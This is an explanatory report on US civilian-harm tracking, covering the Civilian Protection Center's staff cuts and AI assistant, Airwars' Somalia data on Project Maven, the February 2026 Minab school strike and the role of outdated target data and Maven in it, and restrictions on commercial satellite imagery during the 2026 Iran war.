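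The official report also contradicts itself. For a strike near Saada, its table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text below swaps the two figures, a mismatch that a very simple program would have caught. The mistake is probably in the text, because the report's totals and Airwars' account both match the table.

Even so, the US publishes more than almost any other country about the civilians its forces kill. Hegseth told Congress in May 2026 that no country takes more measures to minimize civilian harm, and Airwars contrasted this claim with the cuts. An annual report helps anyone checking, because it gives them an official figure for each strike to dispute. But the military still needs people to work out those figures.

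### What the AI assistant does

In July 2026 The Intercept described the center's annual report, which the department had not yet released but has since posted. The center's staff had fallen from about 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, seven civilians and two service members. The department calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, though 31 of 40 is more than three-quarters. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The article also reported the end of the database and the development of an AI assistant, which it said had cut the time needed for "civilian assessments" by 97 percent.

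The Department of War report is more specific about the assistant:

- It is a prototype that the center built by adding its own guidance on civilian harm to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already used.
- Its purpose is to help military staff quickly analyze data on the "civilian environment", such as where people live and which buildings they depend on, during operations.
- The center and a company also piloted a version connected to the Maven Smart System.
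- In Scarlet Dragon, an exercise of the 18th Airborne Corps, the pilot let civil affairs staff validate information about the civilian environment in 97 percent less time.
- Three other Army corps asked for access to improved versions.

The 97 percent figure therefore describes checking information about civilians near an operation. Assessing civilian harm is a different task because it involves deciding after a strike whether it killed anyone and why. The report does not indicate that the assistant does this, or that anyone has used it in a real operation, so the phrase "AI assessments" in The Intercept's headline is broader than the evidence supports.

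There is also no evidence that the assistant replaced the staff. The department attributes the cuts to changes in its spending priorities, and the center's own specialists developed the prototype. The Intercept does not say that software took over the jobs, but a reader could easily infer it because the headline puts the two developments side by side. The 31 people who left had trained commands, advised them during operations and helped them interview survivors, and the assistant's listed functions include none of this work.

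The time saved is hard to interpret because the department gives neither the starting time nor the error rate. A 97 percent reduction would cut ten hours of work to 18 minutes, for example. Some of the saving could come from staff accepting wrong entries faster than before. An exercise would have been a good place to measure errors, since organizers can establish in advance what is at each location.

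The assistant could still be valuable. The center also developed a layer for Maven's map that shows the civilian environment, which an official told The Intercept gave civilians a "better layer of protection". A planner who can see a clinic alongside the target is less likely to bomb it. But if the layer omits the clinic, investigators who rely on it after the strike may also miss harm to patients.

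AI might also help with counting. The center commissioned the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that works for the Pentagon, to study how to assess civilian harm in a large war. Among other things, the institute recommended using AI to analyze the data and working with nongovernmental groups to collect more of it. A program could match outside allegations to strike logs and find the relevant video, which might shorten a backlog like the one for Yemen. But a program that relied on the 2017 logs would have given the same result as the analysts, who doubted the strike on the Qaiyara water facility.

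The cancelled database would have collected past incidents in a standard form, including what commands had learned from them, so that investigators could see which kinds of site the military kept getting wrong. Investigators could also have used these records to check whether an AI tool's information about a neighborhood had been accurate. The department stopped paying for the database but kept working on software for use before a strike.

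### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars, in partnership with The Intercept, published a study of whether the arrival of military AI had changed the number of civilians killed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses the journalist Katrina Manson's finding that US forces introduced Project Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017 at a base in Somalia, where the US had long been fighting the Islamist insurgent group al-Shabaab. It compares Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date and the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version in The Intercept, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

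| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths and the higher rate per strike for the other 19. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. About nine strikes harmed civilians in the first period and at least 31 in the second, and with numbers this small, the difference in share could easily be chance.

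The increase in strikes could itself be an effect of Maven, which was meant to find more targets more quickly. But US policy changed in the same year. President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the Pentagon let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have produced more strikes and more deaths without any AI. Shabibi acknowledges these factors and also mentions greater use of private contractors.

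The dates might help separate the explanations. The looser rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so strikes between March and December 2017 took place under the new rules but without AI. If those strikes killed civilians at the same rate as later ones, the rules would be the more likely cause. Airwars has the strike dates, but there may have been too few strikes in those nine months for a firm answer.

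A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Only the military can do this, because which strikes used the software is classified. That secrecy also limits what critics and supporters can claim. The study found no evidence for advocates' claim that AI reduces harm, but the same policy changes could have hidden an improvement. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures for Somalia.

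Manson also reports that the first Maven models were less than 30 percent accurate at detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

Maven's role in a particular attack is known in one case outside Somalia. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The military rejected his claim that the attack had harmed civilians and never released the results of a second review. There was a vehicle,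 as Maven detected, but the dispute is about who was inside, which a detection model doesn't establish.

Airwars' counts are also uncertain, because they depend on local reporting in areas where al-Shabaab has a reason to exaggerate and witnesses may have a reason to keep quiet. But the official count is a poor alternative. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* gives an estimate of 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces had confirmed five.

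The military has since revised its count for one of the strikes in the study's second period. Africa Command, the US headquarters responsible for Somalia, had accepted that a strike near El Burr on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. It reopened the case because civil society groups sent it new information. Its investigators used new methods to re-examine video they had had from the beginning, and they interviewed more people. In 2025 they concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy.

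Such corrections will be harder to obtain for recent strikes. There were a record 132 in 2025, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026). Africa Command's announcements no longer include casualty assessments, though Oladipo reports that the command described this pause as temporary. Some announcements also don't name the area hit. Without a location, Airwars may be unable to tell whether a US strike caused a death reported in a village, and the command can more easily reply that it has no record of a strike there.

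## The Minab school strike: how a targeting error came to light

A strike on a primary school in Minab, a town in southeastern Iran, left far more public evidence than the recent strikes in Somalia. It came on 28 February 2026, the first morning of the US-Israeli war against Iran, and people at the scene filmed the rubble. Within two weeks, reporters and researchers had shown where the missiles landed and that they were almost certainly American, but could not tell why US forces had aimed at a school. That explanation comes mostly from anonymous officials who described a Pentagon investigation, because the Pentagon had not published its report by mid-October.

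### How a school stayed on the target list

The building was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which answers to Iran's supreme leader. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), it became a school more than a decade ago. It was one of over 30 schools named Shajareh Tayyebeh, which serve families with ties to the Guard or the state, though this one also took other local children.

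The change was visible from above. According to Military Times, Amnesty International found that a wall appeared between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. The school also had a website.

US target records still described the building as a Guard naval facility. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a remark in an intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the US uses to develop targets, and nobody passed the remark to commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times in later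 years without updating the database.

Accounts differ on how much the analyst understood. An official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, while the Los Angeles Times describes a remark about changes at the site. Identifying the building as a school should have been enough to stop a strike, but a note about new walls might only have prompted another look.

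The last chances to correct the record came just before the war, when diplomatic talks collapsed and staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets. Much of the intelligence on them was over ten years old, according to a CNN report relayed by Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites largely unverified. The software used to develop targets showed alerts when information needed to be verified again, and one of CNN's sources said "it was obviously old info," but commanders who wanted to move quickly set the alerts aside.

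The imagery may have been recent enough to show a school. The New York Times reported that it was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the pitch and painted walls were already there. The label would then have been more out of date than the photographs, and reviewers who trusted the label had little reason to look for a playground.

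Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff called parents to fetch their children. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16, when many families had not yet arrived, and the second less than a minute later. Bloomberg's account of the investigation also describes two missiles, both long-range Tomahawk cruise missiles. An Iranian education official counted three attacks, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

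### Between 156 and 168 dead

Rescuers searched collapsed concrete for the dead, and families could recognize many of them only by a sock or a ring. Nobody outside Iran could count the bodies. Airwars (2026) collected the figures given by Iranian officials and media, and the Associated Press obtained the hospital's first estimate from a resident.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Dead |
|---|---|---|
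| 28 February | Doctors at the local hospital | at least 108 |
| 1 March | Iran's education ministry | 149 students |
| Early March | Iranian state media | 168 |
| 9 April | The Minab prosecutor | 156, including 120 students |
| By October | Airwars | 157 to 168, including at least 123 children |

The prosecutor's lower figure deserves more weight than the 168 because it came after forensic work, including DNA tests, and because it was inconvenient for Iran, which had already made 168 a symbol. Iran's footballers wore the number on their jackets when they arrived at the World Cup, and its negotiators called their team "Minab 168".

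Airwars does not add a government's names to its minimum count until it finds independent sources for them, and it found such sources for 152 of the prosecutor's 156 names. It has since raised its minimum to 157, all identified by name, although one passage in its record still gives 152. Many of its sources are Iranian news interviews, so they are not free of state influence. But inventing 157 people whose relatives, ages and classes fit together would be much harder than inventing a total.

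Some American reports give higher death tolls. The Los Angeles Times reported nearly 200 dead, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported about 180. A likely source is a version of the state media count, quoted by Aydogan, that lists 168 children and 14 teachers. Other accounts give 168 as the total for everyone killed, so adding the 14 teachers probably counts them twice.

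Some also doubted that the toll was real. In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the journalist Banafsheh Zand noted that only sources close to the regime had confirmed it, and asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. Her first point was fair in March, but the school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. The prosecutor's list includes 73 boys.

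### A target database from the 1980s

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the official target database, MIDB. According to The Decoder's summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. An observation in another system doesn't change MIDB until somebody enters it there. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB.

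The Pentagon knew about these weaknesses. During the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which had questioned the F-117's hit rate in the 1990s, reported long-standing deficiencies in the system. The DIA has been building an automated successor, MARS, but it is years behind schedule. When asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson said the agency's analysts did thorough work but did not address either issue.

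Errors of this kind can happen without AI. According to TRT World, flawed intelligence led US forces to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, during the Kosovo war, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. The crew hit the building they had been sent to hit, so cockpit video would have shown a successful strike.

Two other safeguards could have caught the error in Minab. The first is the Pentagon's no-strike list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date, and that cuts to the center ended its work on updating the list. The second is target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first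 day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command, which ran the strikes, reviewed its targets, but it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting.

### What is known about Maven and Claude

There is no good evidence for early speculation that AI had chosen the school. The building was already in the target records, and The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

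Reports disagree about what Claude, the language model inside the Maven Smart System, did in the campaign. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times says Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times says Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts may partly describe the same work, because a model that ranks entries from a database can seem to be suggesting targets. None of them shows what, if anything, Claude did with the school's entry.

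Bloomberg described the investigators' findings in September, and The New Indian Express summarized its report. The site's old classification entered Maven, which combined it with other information and helped set priorities. Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target, and all were confident that the site was military. They had separate jobs but started from the same label, so their errors were correlated.

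Investigators also found that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing showed its software was at fault. No published evidence shows that the software malfunctioned. But after the strike Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, which suggests that users had wanted a function that Maven lacked.

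This finding is hard to reconcile with CNN's report of alerts. Staff who saw warnings that the data was old could not also have taken the absence of warnings as a sign that it was current. Both accounts could still be true if the alerts appeared in a different program, or if the officers who dismissed them were not the people who trusted Maven. The unpublished report may settle the matter. The answer affects whether the remedy is to have programmers add a missing warning or to make one that commanders set aside harder to dismiss.

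### The case that people were at fault

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, many former officials blame the strike on outdated information that people had supplied to the software. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill its posts. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan: the 2015 attack on a medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, which killed ten civilians.

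This view is convincing about where the error began and who must answer for it, since people failed to update the record and commanders chose the pace. It explains less about why nobody caught the error. People were wrong to expect Maven to catch stale data, but they could not have made that mistake without the system. The pace also depended on software, which helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in a day and, with Israel, 13,000 in a month.

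*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who said in November that the systems had largely done what their makers programmed them to do, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said the targeting systems exist to produce as many potential military targets as possible, and that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. If so, the software can work as designed while each target gets fewer checks.

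### How outsiders identified the school and the missile

Reports of the attack reached social media just after 11:30 that day. CBS News matched footage of a smoking building, decorated with paintings of crayons, children and an apple, to a location in Minab close to two Guard sites. Three open-source researchers, who work from public images and posts, separately arrived at the same coordinates, as one of them described in New Lines Magazine. This established where the attack happened but not who carried it out. Accounts that favored restoring Iran's monarchy were already claiming that a Guard rocket had misfired.

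Less than a week after the strike, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that American military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. The investigators had not finished, and Reuters could not find out what evidence they had. A munitions specialist who examined satellite images and videos for Reuters thought that several air-delivered weapons had hit the school and the base at almost the same time. He cautioned that investigators would normally need fragments to determine whose weapons they were.

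The best public evidence was a video that Mehr, an Iranian news agency, released on 8 March. It showed a missile hitting a building near the school. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that eight munitions experts had reviewed the video and that the missile was a Tomahawk. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. President Trump said, without evidence, that Iran might have fired one itself.

Mehr had an interest in blaming the US, and its video did not show the school being hit. But The New York Times used satellite images, social media posts and verified videos to show that the school and the naval base were hit at about the same time. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that the entry holes were nearly vertical, which suggested precise strikes from high above rather than a stray rocket from the base next door. On 11 March, eleven days after the strike, The New York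 Times reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the US responsible and traced the error to outdated data from the DIA.

The researchers did this work remotely. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day, and families feared punishment for talking to foreign media. The researchers had no ground survey like those in Kosovo or northern Iraq, but they had many kinds of evidence from people who disagreed about almost everything else, so one group's error or lie was unlikely to appear in all of it.

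### What the Pentagon's investigation added

An official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. In public, Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. On 13 March he announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a formal inquiry. Trump said in late June that he had not read the report and did not think the US was to blame.

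The general submitted the report in April, and Central Command was still reviewing it months later. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end". In July, Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a CNN report, said that the final phase had not begun. Less than a month after the 2021 Kabul strike, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and given details.

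Appointing an outside general partly protected the inquiry from the interests of those who had planned the strike. The general could question people and read files that no reporter would see. But Cooper had ordered the inquiry, and the command that had carried out the attack received the findings and kept them. By contrast, an inspector general such as SIGAR could publish its own reports.

Most of what the public knows about the cause came from leaks. The press reported the analyst's 2019 remark on 28 June, the dismissed alerts in July, and the reliance on Maven in September. Bloomberg also learned that nobody from Central Command's reduced civilian-harm team had reviewed the site. Outsiders could not have learned any of this from images. But the accounts are anonymous, some come from people who opposed the cuts and may have stressed their effect, and outsiders cannot check them against the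 full report.

An independent UN fact-finding mission on Iran presented its own findings, which are not binding, to the Human Rights Council in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in the town of Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people.

In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to hold the report until after the congressional elections. Officials said it had been all but complete for several months, while the Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was ongoing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. As described, the bill sets no date for completion, so the Pentagon could delay the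 deadline by keeping the investigation open.

### The same data or a different map

More AI fed by the same database could repeat the error and make it look better supported. A planner who asks a language model why a building is a valid target may get a fluent paragraph based on one old entry, and the next reviewer may mistake that paragraph for a second source. Software's confidence scores can also be badly wrong. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence, an Air Force general told Defense One. He blamed the training data.

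It is uncertain how far this happened in Minab. The Air Force program was an experiment, and there is no evidence that an image model misread the school. Leaks document the reviewers' high confidence well, but people had trusted the wrong entry for years before Maven handled it. The strongest evidence that software made things worse is that staff expected it to flag what they had not checked.

AI could also have prevented the strike. Targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that a program could compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Former officials told Semafor that there was a fair amount of public information about the school. If a program had found the school's website and compared satellite images from 2013 and 2018, the results would have given analysts two reasons to question the label. Neither reason would have come from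 MIDB, so in that sense the comparison would be an independent check, even if Palantir ran it inside Maven.

The program's value depends on how many false alarms it produces. Suppose that 1,000 targets include five schools or clinics, and that the program catches four of them and wrongly flags one in twenty of the other targets. Staff would have about 54 flags to examine, and at half an hour each, a few analysts could finish the 27 hours of work in a day. Flagging every old record might instead have produced hundreds of warnings, of a kind that commanders in a hurry had already dismissed. A warning that a website lists a primary school at the target's address is also harder to dismiss than one that the entry is overdue for review.

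A person would still have to judge each flag raised by a comparison with public maps, because an enemy could mark a barracks as a school. Such maps also often omit small clinics and village schools. A test of what the comparison would have returned for Minab on 27 February would be the most useful evidence, but nobody appears to have published one. From what is known, the school was an easy case for the program, and this kind of check takes few enough resources to be worth running even if it misses harder cases.

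### Errors that nobody films

Much of the evidence about the Minab strike existed because children died. Parents were on their way to the school when the missiles hit, and crowds dug through the rubble. The Iranian government had strong reason to broadcast the funerals. The school's murals made it easy to identify where footage was filmed, and someone was filming nearby when another missile arrived because there was a naval base next door.

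Suppose the Guard had instead turned the building into a furniture store, and the missile had hit it while it was closed and empty. An analyst would have seen a collapsed roof on what the database listed as a Guard facility, and would probably have recorded a success. The owner might have complained, but few people abroad would have heard during an internet blackout, and the old label would have gone unquestioned.

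The military's own checks do not seem to have found the error first. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said that when the news surfaced, the military knew it had struck in the area but needed time to verify Iran's claim that a school had been hit. The 2019 remark emerged because investigators already knew which building to ask about. We can therefore infer little from Minab about how many other old labels were wrong, although given the reported age of the data, this was unlikely to be the only one.

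Auditors could estimate how many targets were mislabelled by using Khan and Gopal's method in northern Iraq. They would pick 100 of the first day's targets at random, rather than starting from reported deaths, and establish what each site was on 28 February. If one label in twenty was wrong, a sample of that size would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing every error. Software could do much of the comparison, but the auditors would need the target list, which is secret, and recent images of each site. Satellite companies restricted access to their images during the war.

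## Damage claims in the 2026 Iran war and the withheld satellite images

Satellite images from the first days of the war helped outsiders explain the Minab strike. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company whose 200-odd satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, began delaying its images of the region on 6 March. In April it withheld almost all its images of the region taken since 9 March. The first American bombing campaign lasted 38 days, so outsiders lacked their best source for its last four weeks. Meanwhile, Central Command was using AI to screen the enormous amount of data it collected.

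### What Maven does after a strike

According to the White House's 8 April count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. If a first look at the damage to each target takes an analyst an hour, an average day's targets would occupy more than 40 analysts for an eight-hour shift. Judging whether the damaged sites could still function would take more time. Commanders have good reason to want software for this work, but there is little public evidence about what the software did.

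Officials have described the military's use of AI in the campaign mostly in general terms. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) quotes Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, who said that AI first screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. He declined to name the tools but said they do not make targeting decisions. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that the campaign had "leveraged" Maven to strike its 13,000 targets. A Pentagon spokesperson added that Maven can search large libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action, but the Pentagon would not give specific examples from Iran.

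The spokesperson did give usage figures. Classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next. Peak daily use, measured in tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process), rose 4,425 percent and at one point reached about 20 billion. Staff were putting far more text through the models, but the figures don't show how much of it concerned damage or how often the output was right.

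Outside analysts have given more specific accounts, based partly on inference. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Maven as a set of components, including one for battle damage assessment. That component is older than any large language model, so Claude is probably an addition that makes the other parts easier to use. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association wrote that Maven takes minutes to generate new target lists, among other outputs, from damage reports. Both accounts are plausible, but neither traces an actual target in Iran from the strike to the assessment.

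They also leave unclear what the software analyzes. If it summarizes reports, it depends on an analyst who has already looked at the images. If it compares images from before and after a strike, it makes the first observation, and the analyst may see only the places it has marked. Errors would enter at a different point in each case, so an auditor would need to know which kind of program Central Command was using.

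The human steps before a strike are fairly clear. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes intelligence staff who build a database of possible targets, specialists who match weapons to them, a lawyer who advises the commander, and planners and operations staff who turn the choices into orders. Pentagon policy requires people to select the targets. Officials have been much vaguer about what happens in the hours after a strike, including whether a person must agree before a target is marked as destroyed.

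### How an assessment feeds the next target list

The assessment matters because it determines where the next bombs go. Targets stay on the list until analysts judge them destroyed. If strikes destroyed 80 percent of the 13,000 targets, and analysts misjudged 10 percent of the destroyed targets and 10 percent of the intact ones, they would report 1,040 destroyed targets as intact and 260 intact targets as destroyed. The reported success rate would be 74 percent, slightly below the true rate.

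The individual errors would still do harm. Planners would send crews back to 1,040 destroyed sites, where rescuers or returning residents might be, and would leave 260 working sites alone. Analysts would tend to catch the first kind of error, because they would assess the damage again after a second strike. Nobody would have much reason to recheck the 260 working sites, so those errors might last until Iran fired from one of them.

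Speed makes this worse if Klare is right that the list follows within minutes, because a functional damage assessment cannot be ready by then. But slow assessments can also lead to lost lives and wasted bombs, as happened with the extra strikes on Tallil's bunker in 1991. A fast provisional list would be a clear improvement if somebody revised it when better evidence came in, but it isn't publicly known whether Central Command's staff did so.

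Stanley responds to worries about error by arguing that people and machines both make mistakes, and that a good team of the two would make far fewer. The team will do better only if the analyst judges the damage before seeing the software's label, because otherwise the analyst's errors will be correlated with the software's.

### Targets struck and forces destroyed

The White House said that the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air defense targets and 1,450 industrial targets, and that all of them were legitimate military targets. The New York Times and others reported that civilian buildings had been destroyed. Like the Tomahawk launch rate from the Gulf War, the count measures what the attacker did, not the damage that resulted. A direct hit on a full missile store counts the same as a hole in the roof of an empty shed.

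The best independent evidence about Iran's losses came in early July, when Planet restored access to its images of almost 800 sites in Iran. The BBC examined them with analysts from Janes, a defense intelligence company. According to LB.ua's *BBC* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, the images confirmed considerable damage to Iran's military infrastructure. They showed destroyed ammunition depots, missile facilities, naval bases, hangars, piers and air defense positions, along with wrecked aircraft, sunken ships and cratered runways. The worst damage was around the southern port city of Bushehr. In Isfahan province, which has important nuclear sites, dozens of buildings on military bases were destroyed or badly damaged.

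This confirms the claim that the campaign did heavy damage to Iran's bases above ground. Evidence of that damage was among the withheld images for more than three months, so the restriction hid some of the Pentagon's successes along with anything that embarrassed it.

The images do not show which strikes were American and which were Israeli. The 800 sites cannot be compared with the 13,000 targets, since one air base may contain dozens of targets, and nobody outside the military can calculate a success rate without the target list. A release that favored heavily bombed sites would make the campaign look more effective than a random sample would.

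The largest gap in the satellite evidence is how much military strength Iran has left. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), a satellite trade press article, reports that the restored images show rapid fortification of underground military sites. Iran may have kept missiles in tunnels under bases that look ruined from above, and no photograph of the surface can show how many. Iraq's weapons program similarly survived the bombing of most of its listed sites. A classified estimate based on intercepts and human sources would be better evidence of Iran's remaining strength than thousands more images. If such an estimate contradicted the White House's account, the public would probably learn of it only through a leak.

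### From a four-day delay to an indefinite hold

Planet tightened its rules three times in a month, then loosened them for part of Iran. *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives the most detailed account of the first stages.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Planet holds new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones for four days |
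| 11 March | The delay becomes 14 days and covers all of Iran and nearby allied bases |
| 4 April | Planet withholds images indefinitely, reaching back to 9 March, and releases some case by case |
| Early July | Planet restores images of almost 800 sites in Iran, but most of the region stays restricted |
| November | Restrictions cover wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon |

Some customers noticed that images were missing before they knew why. Hvylya's *Planet Labs extends satellite blackout over Middle East*, which relays an analysis in The Economist, describes a researcher who found on 6 March that images of the Iranian coast he had viewed the day before were gone.

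In March, Planet presented the delays as its own choice. It had consulted experts inside and outside government, but a spokesperson told reporters that no government had required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. But in an April email to customers, Planet said the US government had asked all satellite image providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold". The company expected the policy to last until the war ended and promised to release images for urgent needs or in the public interest. TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would not say whether it had made the request.

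Vantor, the other large American provider, formerly called Maxar, said that the government had not contacted it. According to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely* (2026), Vantor applied controls it had long reserved for times of conflict, which can limit who may order new images or buy old ones. In March it had said it would not delay images for journalists in its news program, though it has never given news outlets images of American or allied forces. CJR found that Vantor released some pictures of the region early in the war, mostly of damage to Iranian sites, but stopped within days. While the releases lasted, the public could see much more of what the US had hit than of what Iran had hit.

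Since 1992, every American satellite company has needed a federal license that lets the government order it to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used this power, called shutter control. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In a 2020 rule change, the government promised that any restriction would cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

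A request avoids that promise because the company complies voluntarily. Planet could have refused, but the government is its largest customer, or close to it. Satellite operators earn up to 59 percent of their revenue from US defense and intelligence agencies, according to *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. The investigation also found gaps in the available images far from Iran, including over Edwards Air Force Base in California, Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete and South Sudan.

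The July release did not end the restrictions. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed another New York Times report that they had spread to places where the US has no official military presence. On 30 November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) still listed Gaza and southern Lebanon among the restricted areas, where the images help people assess civilian harm. Planet has continued to release individual images, such as one of a Saudi airport, dated 18 September, that Reuters distributed. It is less clear how much of Iran customers can now see, especially since American forces resumed operations there in July.

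The rules may become stricter. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), published on 2 December, the House Intelligence Committee has formally asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial satellite industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government.

### The security argument

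Planet said it withheld the images because an enemy might use them to attack American and allied forces and civilians. The danger was real. On 2 March CNN published a picture of a smoking operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. Iranian planners need damage assessments as much as American planners do, and a fresh picture like that would help them decide whether to send another drone.

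But CJR found no evidence that Iran's forces had used images from any American company. Several news organizations reported that Iran received targeting data from Russia and images from China. In May the US imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying images to Iran. One of the firms had built and launched a satellite that Iran acquired in 2024. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il describes as the head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said China could easily provide pictures of the same areas, which would defeat the American restrictions.

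That weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Iran may not get pictures from China as often as Planet takes them, and American images would let it check the Chinese ones. Restricting American images probably made Iran's work somewhat harder for the first days after each strike.

The case for withholding the images indefinitely is weaker than the case for delaying their release. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem". He is probably right about ships, aircraft and troops, since they will usually have moved. Fixed buildings were already visible in pictures taken before the war. Delayed images could still reveal information that stays useful for months, such as whether a damaged radar has been replaced. Iran would want to know that, but so would a member of Congress who had been told that the damage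 was slight.

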